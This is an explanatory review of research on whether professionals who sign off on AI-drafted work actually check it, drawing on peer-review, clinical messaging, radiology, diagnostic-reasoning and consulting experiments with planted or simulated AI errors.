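# Evidence on whether accountable reviewers rubber-stamp AI-drafted work

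## What review before sign-off is and how it is tested

Review before sign-off means that a named person must read a piece of work and approve it before anyone uses it. Hospitals, law firms and engineering companies relied on it long before AI could draft work. For example, a partner signs a junior lawyer's letter, and a senior engineer approves a colleague's calculation. Many organisations now use an AI system in place of the junior to produce a message, an analysis, some code or a proposed decision. A professional reads the draft, edits it where necessary and approves it. If the result is wrong, the professional answers for it to a client, an employer, a regulator or a court.

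All of this assumes that the person who signs has also checked the work. Researchers have tested that assumption in experiments and in workplace records. Their results are easy to misread without agreed definitions, because words like "oversight" and "rubber-stamp" cover several kinds of behaviour.

An *accountable reviewer* is a person who must approve work before it is used and who answers for it afterwards. An *AI draft* is work that an AI system has produced for that person to approve, change or reject. In software, the draft usually arrives as a *pull request*, a proposed code change that others can review before it becomes part of the product. A *silent approval* is when the human reviewer approves a pull request without writing any comment.

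*Rubber-stamping* means approving work without the checking that could have revealed an error in it, though people often use the term more loosely. Imagine three accountants who approve AI-drafted tax returns. Tom clicks "approve" on forty returns without opening them. Ines reads every return but misses a deduction that appears twice. Ruth knows that the software copies each client's address from last year's file, that the copy has never been wrong, and that a mistake would only mean reissuing one letter, so she leaves the addresses unread and spends the time on the deductions. Only Tom plainly deserves to be accused of rubber-stamping, though a critic who found a mistake in any of these returns might accuse all three. Ines did check, so telling her to take her duties seriously would probably achieve little, but a clearer layout or a second reader might help. Ruth did rubber-stamp the addresses,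 but she may have been right to do so.

Whether Ruth was right depends on how much checking the system's real error rate and the stakes warrant. Checking less than that is called *complacency*. Ruth is complacent if addresses go wrong more often than she believes, or if the errors do more damage than she believes. Working out exactly how much checking is warranted requires a formal account of the effort it takes and the harm it prevents.

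Scrutiny can also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with machines. The *workload effect* is the loss of scrutiny caused by too much work or too little time, regardless of who or what produced the work. Someone with two hundred items to clear by five o'clock will read fast even if a colleague wrote them. The *low-prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets in a search when targets are rare, so a reviewer who meets one faulty draft in a hundred may miss a larger share of them than one who meets one in five. Only *automation bias* depends on the source. It is the tendency to accept an output, or fail to look for contrary evidence, because it comes from a machine. In a real office the three tend to occur together, since an AI system can bring more drafts, fewer errors per draft and a machine author at the same time. To separate them, a researcher has to change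 only the stated author of a draft when testing automation bias, and only the number of drafts when testing the workload effect.

### How misses turn into errors in finished work

Three rates describe what happens to errors on their way through review. The *draft error rate* is the share of drafts that contain an error before review. The *miss rate* is the share of those faulty drafts that the reviewer approves with the error still in them. The *escaped-error rate* is the share of all approved work that still contains an error, and this is the one that clients and patients have to live with. If the reviewer repairs whatever she catches and approves every draft in the end, then

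escaped-error rate = draft error rate × miss rate.

Suppose an office reviews 1,000 drafts a month, and then replaces its AI system with a more accurate one. The reviewers notice the improvement and check less carefully. The figures below are invented.

| | Draft error rate | Miss rate | Faulty drafts | Caught | Escaped | Escaped-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 20% | 30% | 200 | 140 | 60 | 6% |
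| New system, large improvement | 5% | 60% | 50 | 20 | 30 | 3% |
| New system, modest improvement | 10% | 70% | 100 | 30 | 70 | 7% |

Reviewers have become much worse at catching errors with either new system. Yet the office sends out half as many errors as before with the large improvement, and more than before with the modest one. The miss rate alone therefore doesn't show whether less scrutiny has come with better or worse work.

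Finished work gets worse only when the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the one by which draft errors shrank. If draft errors fall from 20% to 10%, finished work gets worse once the miss rate more than doubles, from 30% to above 60%. If draft errors fall from 20% to 5%, finished work can't get worse, because even a reviewer who approved everything unread would let through 5%, which is below the original 6%.

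That is a real argument for relaxing, but it is incomplete. The formula counts all errors equally, while the ones that remain in a better system's drafts may be harder to see or more harmful. Volume matters too. If the office uses the time it has saved to approve 3,000 drafts a month, an escaped-error rate of 3% means 90 errors in circulation where there used to be 60. And if reviewers had kept to their old standard, they would have let through only 15 of the 50 faulty drafts in the second row, so relaxing let through 15 more errors a month, which the hours saved may or may not justify.

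If reviewers reject the faulty drafts they catch, fewer drafts are approved. Under the old system, the same 60 errors would be among 860 approved drafts, an escaped-error rate of about 7%.

### Ways of measuring scrutiny

Outside an experiment, nobody knows the draft error rate with certainty, because when a reviewer misses an error, often nobody else has noticed it either. Researchers can avoid this problem by using *planted errors*, which are mistakes they put into a draft on purpose. They then know what a reviewer should have found and can calculate the miss rate by counting the planted errors the reviewer missed.

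The method has limitations. To get enough data from each reviewer, researchers usually plant errors more densely than they occur in ordinary work. If the low-prevalence effect holds, reviewers will therefore catch a larger share of errors in the test than they would in ordinary work. The planted errors may also differ from the ones an AI system makes, because researchers choose them. People who know they are in a study may try harder, or less hard because nothing real depends on the outcome. A test also needs to include some sound drafts, since a reviewer who rejected everything would have a miss rate of zero without being useful.

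Workplace records avoid the artificiality but are much harder to interpret. The share of drafts that go out unedited is the easiest figure to collect and probably the weakest evidence. A correct draft that goes out unedited doesn't show whether anyone checked it, because a perfect reviewer would also have left it alone. If 5% of drafts contain errors, reviewers who caught every faulty draft and changed nothing else would send out 95% of drafts unedited. Reviewers who missed 60% of the faulty drafts would send out 98% unedited, and reviewers who never looked would send out 100%. These figures are so close that a few changes to tone or punctuation would be enough to obscure the differences. The unedited share is grounds for suspicion when it is well above the share of drafts that an independent check has found to be correct.

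Time per item is most informative when it is very short. A reviewer who approves a ten-page file in two seconds did not read it then, though they may have read it earlier or a colleague may have read it. Longer times are much harder to interpret. An expert may find something in one minute that a novice misses in ten, and a long review may reflect care, a badly written draft, or a phone call taken while the file was open.

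Written comments are evidence that someone engaged with the work, but a lack of comments doesn't show that nobody did. A reviewer who approves without commenting may have read every line and found nothing to object to, or may have discussed the change with its author in person. Comments also vary in value, since a reviewer can leave ten about variable names without checking whether the program works.

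Another measure is reversals, the cases in which someone later overturns an approved decision, withdraws a change or corrects a letter. Their great advantage is that they concern real errors with real consequences. But someone has to notice the error and contest it, and the people who do so are unlikely to be a fair sample of everyone affected. A low number of reversals may reflect good decisions or discouraged complainants, and a high share of successful appeals describes only the decisions that people chose to appeal. Some reversals also follow from facts that no reviewer could have known at the time.

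### A baseline from work that people wrote

High miss rates on AI drafts would be little evidence of a problem specific to AI if professionals missed just as much in each other's work. Medical journals send submitted papers to outside experts, called peer reviewers, who report on the flaws and recommend whether to publish. In a large test of what these reviewers miss, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, analysed how 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, handled papers with many planted errors.

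*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the same trial, describes the design in more detail. The researchers took three published papers, each describing a randomised trial of a way of organising clinical work, disguised their origin, and added nine major and five minor errors to each. The reviewers received the papers one at a time, several months apart, with the journal's standard guidance and three weeks for each review. They knew that the papers were part of a study, and they were not paid. After the first paper, one group attended a day of training, another received a self-teaching package, and a control group received neither.

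Schroter and colleagues reported in 2008 that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments that can skew a trial's results. The survey *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a separate experiment in which 68% of reviewers did not realise that a fictitious manuscript's results failed to support its conclusions.

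These reviewers were not relying on a machine, and they had weeks to read a single paper. Reviewers can therefore miss this many errors without automation bias or an overloaded queue, so a 70% miss rate on AI drafts would not by itself be evidence of either. It would have to be compared with the miss rate of similar people looking for the same errors in work done without AI.

A serious objection to taking the figure at face value is that the papers were so poor that rejection was the right recommendation, and a reviewer who has found two or three fatal flaws has little reason to look for the other six. Schroter and colleagues acknowledged in 2004 that some reviewers may have stopped for this reason. Trisha Greenhalgh described doing so in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, replying to an article by the former *BMJ* editor Richard Smith. She recalled that she had listed three fatal flaws,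 declared the paper unpublishable and offered to look more closely if the journal wanted more, but it never asked. Hers seems to have been a different *BMJ* experiment, with eight planted errors and 300 reviewers, none of whom found more than five. When researchers ran language models on the 2008 test, the Polish technology site Geekweek raised the same objection, noting that nobody had told the human reviewers to list every error.

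The objection is sound, but it applies only to reviewers who recommended rejection. Those who did not had no such reason to stop looking for errors, yet they found fewer. Fewer than 40% of them identified the biased randomisation in any of the papers, against more than 60% of those who recommended rejection. Some of that gap is to be expected, since people who find little wrong with a paper are less inclined to reject it. Even so, some reviewers missed a basic flaw and did not recommend rejecting the paper. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection were a sizeable minority. On the first paper, 70% of the reviewers who went on to a later one recommended rejection, as did 58% of those who dropped out.

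So the same experiment yields two quite different scores. Reviewers reported about three in ten major errors, and roughly two in three reached the right verdict. Which score is the better guide to the review of AI drafts depends on what the reviewer does next. Someone who can send the whole draft back needs only one good reason. Someone who is expected to repair the draft and sign it needs to find everything, because a person who corrects three of nine mistakes in a letter has sent out a letter with six. (Peer reviewers also differ from accountable reviewers in that they only advise. The editor decides.)

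The trial has other weaknesses, which could bias its results in different directions. Of the 1,256 reviewers the team assessed, 609 agreed to take part. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of scholarly publishing, puts the number who reviewed each paper at between 418 and 522. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 on average, against 2.67), so the later averages probably overstate how many errors reviewers as a whole would find. Some participants searched the literature and discovered that their paper resembled a published one. Some of them assumed that it must be good, while others guessed that somebody had tampered with it and looked harder.

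The trial also offers evidence on how well time spent and written comments measure scrutiny. On the second paper, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the untrained group 2.13, but the time they spent did not differ significantly. All the groups spent the least time on the third paper, yet the average number of errors found was highest there, although the papers may have differed in difficulty. Two editors also scored the quality of each written review, and their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was higher, at 0.91, between two researchers who counted the planted errors each review mentioned.

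The reviewers' own sense of improvement was also a poor guide. About four in five of the trained reviewers who gave an opinion expected their reviews to get better. The largest gain in rated quality was 0.29 points on a five-point scale, and Schroter and colleagues had decided in advance that the smallest difference that would matter to an editor was 0.4. Six months after the training, the benefit was no longer apparent. A later review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

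## Physicians approving AI-drafted messages to patients

Unlike the peer reviewers in the *BMJ* trial, who only advised an editor, a doctor who replies to a patient's message decides what the patient reads and is accountable for it. Many American clinics have a patient portal, a website or app where patients can write to their doctors between visits. Biro and Ratwani report in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* that primary care physicians receive almost 50 such messages a day. Some portals now show the physician an AI-drafted reply, which the physician can send, edit or discard.

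In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, twenty practising primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each handled 18 patient messages in a simulation. Every message came with an AI draft, and four of the drafts contained errors known to the researchers.

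One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. In a third case, the patient described possible signs of a blood clot, and the draft didn't convey how urgent they were. The fourth message was about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that needs urgent treatment, and the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses.

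A careful reader could find the misspelling and the outdated vaccination advice from the drafts alone. The blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts were dangerous mainly because of what they left out. To notice the omissions, a physician had to think about the patient's message, not just check whether the reply sounded right.

The researchers then checked whether each physician's edits had removed the error before the physician "sent" the reply. This measures the text a patient would receive, but it doesn't show what the physician noticed. A physician who saw the misspelling and decided that the patient would understand it anyway would get the same score as one who never saw it.

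According to epocrates, a clinical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians dealt inadequately with each error. Only five flagged the missed ketoacidosis. On average, physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, so a two-thirds miss rate gives an escaped-error rate of about 15% of all drafts.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of 20 physicians, or seven to nine people, sent a given faulty draft without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and still sent the error. An audit that accepted any edit as proof of review would have passed them. Some physicians who made no edits may still have read the draft carefully, since a reply about a stomach virus can seem sensible even on a close reading.

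After the task, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, 90% that they were trustworthy, 95% that they were helpful, and 70% that they were accurate. Only one physician had sent no faulty reply, so at least 14 of the 15 who judged the drafts safe had sent one themselves. They had some grounds for their opinion, since most of the drafts had no known error. Some may have meant that the drafts were safe as long as a physician reviewed them, but physician review had let faulty replies through. A physician who misses an error usually gets no signal that anything went wrong, so using the drafts can build confidence even when the checking is poor.

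### What the simulation can't explain

Biro and Ratwani offer several explanations from earlier research. Physicians may have struggled to think of alternatives once they had seen a plausible diagnosis, or been less critical of drafts that matched their expectations. They may also have relaxed because most of the drafts were good, or relied on the AI because they were overworked. These explanations are reasonable, but the experiment didn't test them. Every physician worked with AI drafts, and there was no comparison group that reviewed drafts by a nurse or colleague, or that answered the same messages without a draft.

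The lack of a group without drafts matters most for the ketoacidosis case. Suppose that 15 of 20 physicians would also have blamed a stomach virus when writing from scratch. The draft would then have done little harm, and the problem would lie in diagnosis by message. If only two would have made that mistake unaided, the draft would have misled about 13 of them. The published result fits either story. (Researchers have studied wrong diagnostic suggestions more directly with radiologists.)

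The other errors raise similar doubts. A physician who hasn't kept up with vaccination guidance might write the same outdated advice without an AI draft, and people also overlook misspellings in letters from colleagues. The *BMJ* reviewers missed a similar share of major errors without AI, although their task was very different. The simulation measured how often physicians missed errors, but a different design would be needed to find out why.

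*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises two smaller studies that did compare replies written with and without a draft. In the study by Chen and colleagues, six radiation oncologists answered hypothetical messages from cancer patients. Their replies were longer and more consistent with one another when they had an AI draft. This suggests that drafts influence what physicians write. A draft could supply advice that a busy doctor would have forgotten, but it could also lead every doctor to leave out the same thing. About 7% of the unedited drafts in that study posed a risk of severe harm or death.

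In the other, more encouraging study, Tailor and colleagues had 13 retina specialists answer 21 questions of the kind patients send. Replies that experts wrote with an AI draft scored best for quality, and the specialists reported saving time. So physicians can improve on a draft, at least when the questions fall within their specialty. But neither study counted how many known errors the physicians let through.

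The Biro experiment was also small. Among 20 physicians, 13 misses give a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 82% for the true miss rate, and 15 misses give one of about 53% to 89%. These intervals overlap too much to show whether omissions are harder to catch than misspellings. All the physicians worked in one hospital system, and the experiment tested only four of the many errors that can occur in a medical message.

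The study also involved no real patients, which may have changed how carefully the physicians worked. More than one in five drafts was faulty, probably a higher share than a usable product would produce, so the low-prevalence effect could make the miss rate even higher in ordinary work.

### What clinicians do with drafts in ordinary work

Clinicians in live pilots used only a minority of AI drafts, which doesn't look like mass approval of unread drafts. Of the 23 studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, seven took place in working medical record systems, where clinicians could start with the AI draft or a blank reply. Average use was no higher than 20%. Use reached 20% in a pilot by Garcia and colleagues with 162 clinicians, and 12% in one by English and colleagues that generated more than 21,000 drafts.

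Afshar and colleagues also found that clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts, but only 2.6% with minimal or no edits. If both figures are shares of all the drafts, clinicians sent about one in seven of the drafts they used with little or no editing. Use rose to 35.8% at a later follow-up, after nurses had joined the physicians, so low use may not last and may vary by profession.

More recent studies have found similar results. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, reviewed 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found low adoption in live pilots and a near-universal need for clinicians to edit drafts before sending them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed computer logs from 75 health professionals in New York and found a usage rate of 19.4%.

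Discarding a bad draft is a form of review, so clinicians' choice to discard some drafts is evidence that they exercise judgement. A faulty draft that nobody uses also can't reach a patient. This selection may explain part of the contrast with the simulation, since clinicians in practice presumably start from the drafts that look best to them.

However, low use of the drafts is weak evidence that clinicians checked them carefully. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so a draft could go unused because the message needed no reply. Clinicians in the pilot by Garcia and colleagues cited tone and relevance as barriers to use, as well as accuracy. A clinician who deletes an overly cheerful opening may not have checked the dose in the next paragraph. The researchers also didn't plant errors in these pilots, so the results can't be used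 to calculate a miss rate.

Time records are also hard to interpret. Tai-Seale and colleagues found that physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took no less time to reply and sent longer replies. The extra reading time could reflect scrutiny or just more text on the screen. Garcia and colleagues found no change in reading or writing time, although clinicians reported less mental workload and exhaustion. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes research at NYU in which a draft saved about 20 seconds per reply, a gain that reviewing and editing might cancel out. All seven live pilots in the review by Hu and colleagues used GPT-4, a model from 2023, so the low use and heavy editing may not hold for the drafts clinicians see today.

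Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, about how much they check AI output. Fifty-six of the 126 respondents used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week, nearly all of them with ChatGPT. On average, these users said they verified 70.3% of outputs line by line before entering them into the record. Almost two-thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care if left uncorrected.

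The 70% figure is an average of users' own estimates, and people may overstate how careful they are. The average counts someone who drafts fifty letters a week as much as someone who drafts two, so clinicians may not have checked 70% of all documents. Fewer than half of the invited staff returned the questionnaire. The documents were mostly referral letters and discharge summaries, which differ from short replies to patients. Users may also have quickly read and corrected some outputs that they didn't verify line by line.

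The 70% estimate measures how often clinicians read outputs closely, while the simulation measured how many errors they missed. Even if the estimate is accurate, clinicians could still miss two-thirds of the errors, because a clinician can read every line of a draft without realising that a child needs emergency care.

In the survey, users who trusted the accuracy of AI output more tended to verify less of it, although the correlation was modest (−0.31). Those who had encountered a clinically relevant error reported verifying 74% of outputs, compared with 64% among those who hadn't. Seeing an error may make people more careful, but people who check more will also find more errors. Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether users who verify less are complacent or are sensibly using their experience to concentrate on the passages most likely to be wrong.

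### Whether editing takes longer than writing

If correcting a draft takes longer than writing a reply, a physician who wants to save time has to discard the draft or lower her standards. Dartmouth's announcement *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reported that physicians may spend more time editing than they would have spent writing. The claim is plausible, but the research behind it didn't measure time or observe physicians editing AI drafts in their daily work. The announcement describes a portal that already uses AI, whereas the research paper states that the hospital didn't allow the researchers' models to be used on live messages.

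What Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, measured was the difference between AI drafts and replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. They trained a language model to go through each clinician's reply sentence by sentence and look for matching content in the draft. Matching content would need no editing. The physician would have to add whatever appeared only in the clinician's reply, and delete whatever appeared only in the draft. The researchers combined the two in a single score:

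score = 2 × P × R / (P + R),

where P is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep and R is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. They interpret the score as the expected reduction in editing work. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions, scored 0.26. On average, clinicians would have kept only 20% of its text, and it contained 43% of what they wanted to say.

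The 26% saving is close to what clinicians' own replies achieved by the same measure. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was 0.24. Doctors evidently answer the same message in very different ways, and the measure counts every such difference as an edit. But a physician may be content to send a reply that she wouldn't have written herself. The score therefore reflects the work needed to turn a draft into one particular clinician's answer, which is probably more than most physicians would do.

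The link between editing and time is based on estimates by Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author. He told Dartmouth that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, but that editing 75% of a draft might take longer than starting from scratch. He guessed that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if physicians needed to edit less than 30% of it. The team plans to measure actual editing time.

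The paper's more useful finding for review is that the drafts usually leave out questions about symptoms. Clinicians asked such questions in 36% of their replies, but only 2% of drafts from models without special instructions or training included them. Those drafts were far more likely to include a medical assessment, at 89% compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that the drug might require a change of diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who checked only whether the draft's statements were true could easily have approved it.

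## Radiologists, physicians and consultants given wrong AI analyses

The physicians who missed about two-thirds of the faulty message drafts were generalists answering everyday questions. Specialists working in their own field might catch more errors, and doctors who have learned how language models go wrong might too. Researchers have tested both ideas by giving professionals wrong AI advice.

Participants in these experiments had to give their own rating, diagnosis or recommendation with an AI suggestion in view, rather than approve a finished draft. That should make rubber-stamping a little harder, because they couldn't finish the task by leaving a draft unchanged, though copying a suggestion takes hardly more effort than clicking "approve".

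### Radiologists with a simulated AI

Radiologists sort mammograms (breast X-rays) into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to categorise 50 mammograms using suggestions from what looked like an AI system. The suggested category was correct for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

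The researchers simulated these suggestions. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, according to a review of AI in diagnosis by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*. The screen also displayed a heatmap, a coloured overlay that real systems use to mark suspicious areas. The simulation let the researchers decide how many suggestions would be wrong and in what way, just as planting errors in a draft does.

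Sánchez explains that the ten correct suggestions came first to make the system credible. Afterwards the system was wrong 30% of the time, and a system with that error rate would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time. A radiologist who noticed the streak therefore had good reason to think the system was better than it was. The experiment shows what radiologists do when a tool starts to fail after they have come to trust it, in part reasonably.

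The table shows how often each group chose the correct category. The group sizes come from the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
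| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even radiologists averaging more than 15 years in the job misread over half of the mammograms for which the suggestion was wrong. Only five radiologists were in this group, and the spread of their scores suggests that the true accuracy of such readers on these mammograms could be anywhere from about 34% to 57%. The same calculation gives about 10% to 29% for the inexperienced group, so the advantage of experience is probably real.

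None of the groups simply copied the system. Every group overruled about a fifth of the system's correct suggestions, since a radiologist who gave a wrong rating despite a correct suggestion must have overruled it. The very experienced radiologists overruled 18% of the correct suggestions and at least 45% of the wrong ones, so they could often tell the two apart. The inexperienced radiologists overruled 20% of the correct suggestions and chose the correct category in 20% of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. They may have rejected other wrong suggestions and picked a different wrong category, but these figures offer little sign that they could tell good advice from bad.

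The 60-point gap in the inexperienced group presumably combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. The researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with reading without AI, the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports. If the inexperienced readers would have rated half of the mammograms correctly on their own, the harm and the help would each account for about 30 points.

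A later study by Taib and colleagues did include unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts, as Sánchez describes. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% on their own and 39% with the AI. The readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. So wrong AI output can make professionals perform worse than they would without it, although this study was small and contained far more AI errors than a screening programme would.

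Experience protected readers more in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI wrongly marked harmless variations in the vessels. Inexperienced readers rated those scans "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

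These experts were resisting false alarms, while Taib's readers were missing cancers that the AI had not marked. An expert can examine a harmless vessel that the AI has marked and dismiss it, but she has no particular spot to examine when the AI leaves a cancer unmarked. This might explain why expertise seems to help with false alarms and not with missed cancers, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure. The mammogram experiment offers some support, since inexperienced radiologists were clearly more likely than experienced ones to follow the system when it suggested too high a category. The physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages faced a difficulty similar to that of Taib's readers when a draft left out an urgent diagnosis.

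Reaching a judgement before seeing the AI's output doesn't guarantee protection either. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 40 radiographers, who take X-rays, and 54 students looked for injury or disease in X-rays of arms and hands. They then saw the output of a real AI system and could change their answers. The system was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its output still made participants more accurate, except when it was wrong and, among students, when injury or disease was present. Each person judged only three examinations, and the answers date from 2021.

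Radiologists can still do better with AI overall. Sánchez reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI. The trial measured the whole screening process and the experiments measured what happened when the AI was wrong, so both results can hold if a system makes few mistakes.

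It is also unclear whether people followed the wrong advice because it came from an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice worsened physicians' diagnoses about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. The radiologists in Cologne and elsewhere who followed the simulated system might have followed a respected colleague just as readily.

### Physicians trained to use AI

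In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could consult ordinary medical references and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, but were free to ignore the recommendations. Half received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant belonged to then scored the diagnostic reasoning.

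The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with partly faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Scores for the physicians' first-choice diagnosis fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. These figures come from the 2025 preprint of the trial, which *NEJM AI* published in 2026.

The averages appear to cover all six patients, although both groups received sound advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the faulty advice lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points on the other three. By the same logic, physicians would have scored about 62% for their first-choice diagnosis when the advice was wrong. That is a serious loss, but these physicians resisted wrong advice more often than the radiologists did. They had over 12 minutes per patient and could use other references. NEJM Clinician's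 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT, so some may have avoided the errors by never looking at the advice.

Every participant had taken the AI training course, so the trial can't show whether training reduces the effect. As Sánchez points out, it shows only that training didn't prevent the effect in this group. The trial was also small. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 enrolled participants, but the results cover only 44.

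*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a later trial of whether warnings about the likely accuracy of each AI recommendation help physicians. The trial used the same arrangement of six patients and three faulty recommendations, but with 72 AI-trained physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups received faulty advice, so the trial doesn't confirm the size of the original effect, but the improvement suggests that physicians with 20 hours of training may still have room to check AI advice better.

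*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In some consultations, an assistant running on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it ran in the background and the physician did not see its suggestions. The researchers could therefore see how often physicians made the same mistake as the AI even when they hadn't seen its suggestions.

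When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis agreed with it in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and in 38.8% where it was hidden. Without the hidden cases for comparison, all of the 55.8% might have looked like deference to the AI. The 17-point difference wasn't statistically significant, and the results are compatible with anything from a slight reduction in shared mistakes to a fivefold increase in their odds.

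This comparison, which the simulation with AI-drafted messages lacked, suggests that many of the shared mistakes had another cause. The Spanish assistant's only input was the conversation between physician and patient, so if the physician failed to ask an important question, the physician and the assistant may both have reached the same wrong diagnosis.

The assistant also did more good than harm in this test. With it, physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. This is encouraging, but the physicians working without the assistant had no access to any reference material, and the authors' affiliations include the company that makes it.

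Physicians can also err by trusting an AI too little. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with ordinary references, and half of them also had GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have prompted it badly or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but the trial didn't test why. A course that taught doctors only to be more suspicious of AI could make them more likely to reject correct suggestions.

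### Consultants working beyond the model's competence

For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in 2023. They randomly assigned 758 management consultants from Boston Consulting Group, an elite firm, to work with or without AI. Those with AI could converse freely with the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023.

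About half of the consultants developed and marketed an idea for a new shoe. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 could help with this work. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their answers much higher.

The other 373 consultants advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that seemed complete and notes from interviews with company insiders. Details in the interviews changed how the figures should be read. The researchers and the firm designed the case so that a consultant could solve it but GPT-4 would give the wrong answer if someone pasted in the instructions and files.

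Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, and they took an average of 38 minutes. With GPT-4, 70.6% were right, in 31 minutes. A third group also received videos and documents on how to use GPT-4 effectively, and only 60% of them were right, in 26 minutes. On average, the two AI groups were about 19 percentage points less likely to be right. (The paper's abstract calls this 19%, but relative to the group without AI it is a fall of about 23%.)

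The third group's result is another reason not to assume that all AI training helps. The materials taught consultants to get more out of GPT-4, which is a different skill from knowing when to doubt it. They improved the quality of work on the shoe task, where GPT-4 was competent, so the same training may have helped with one task and hurt on the other. The difference in accuracy between the two AI groups could still be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08).

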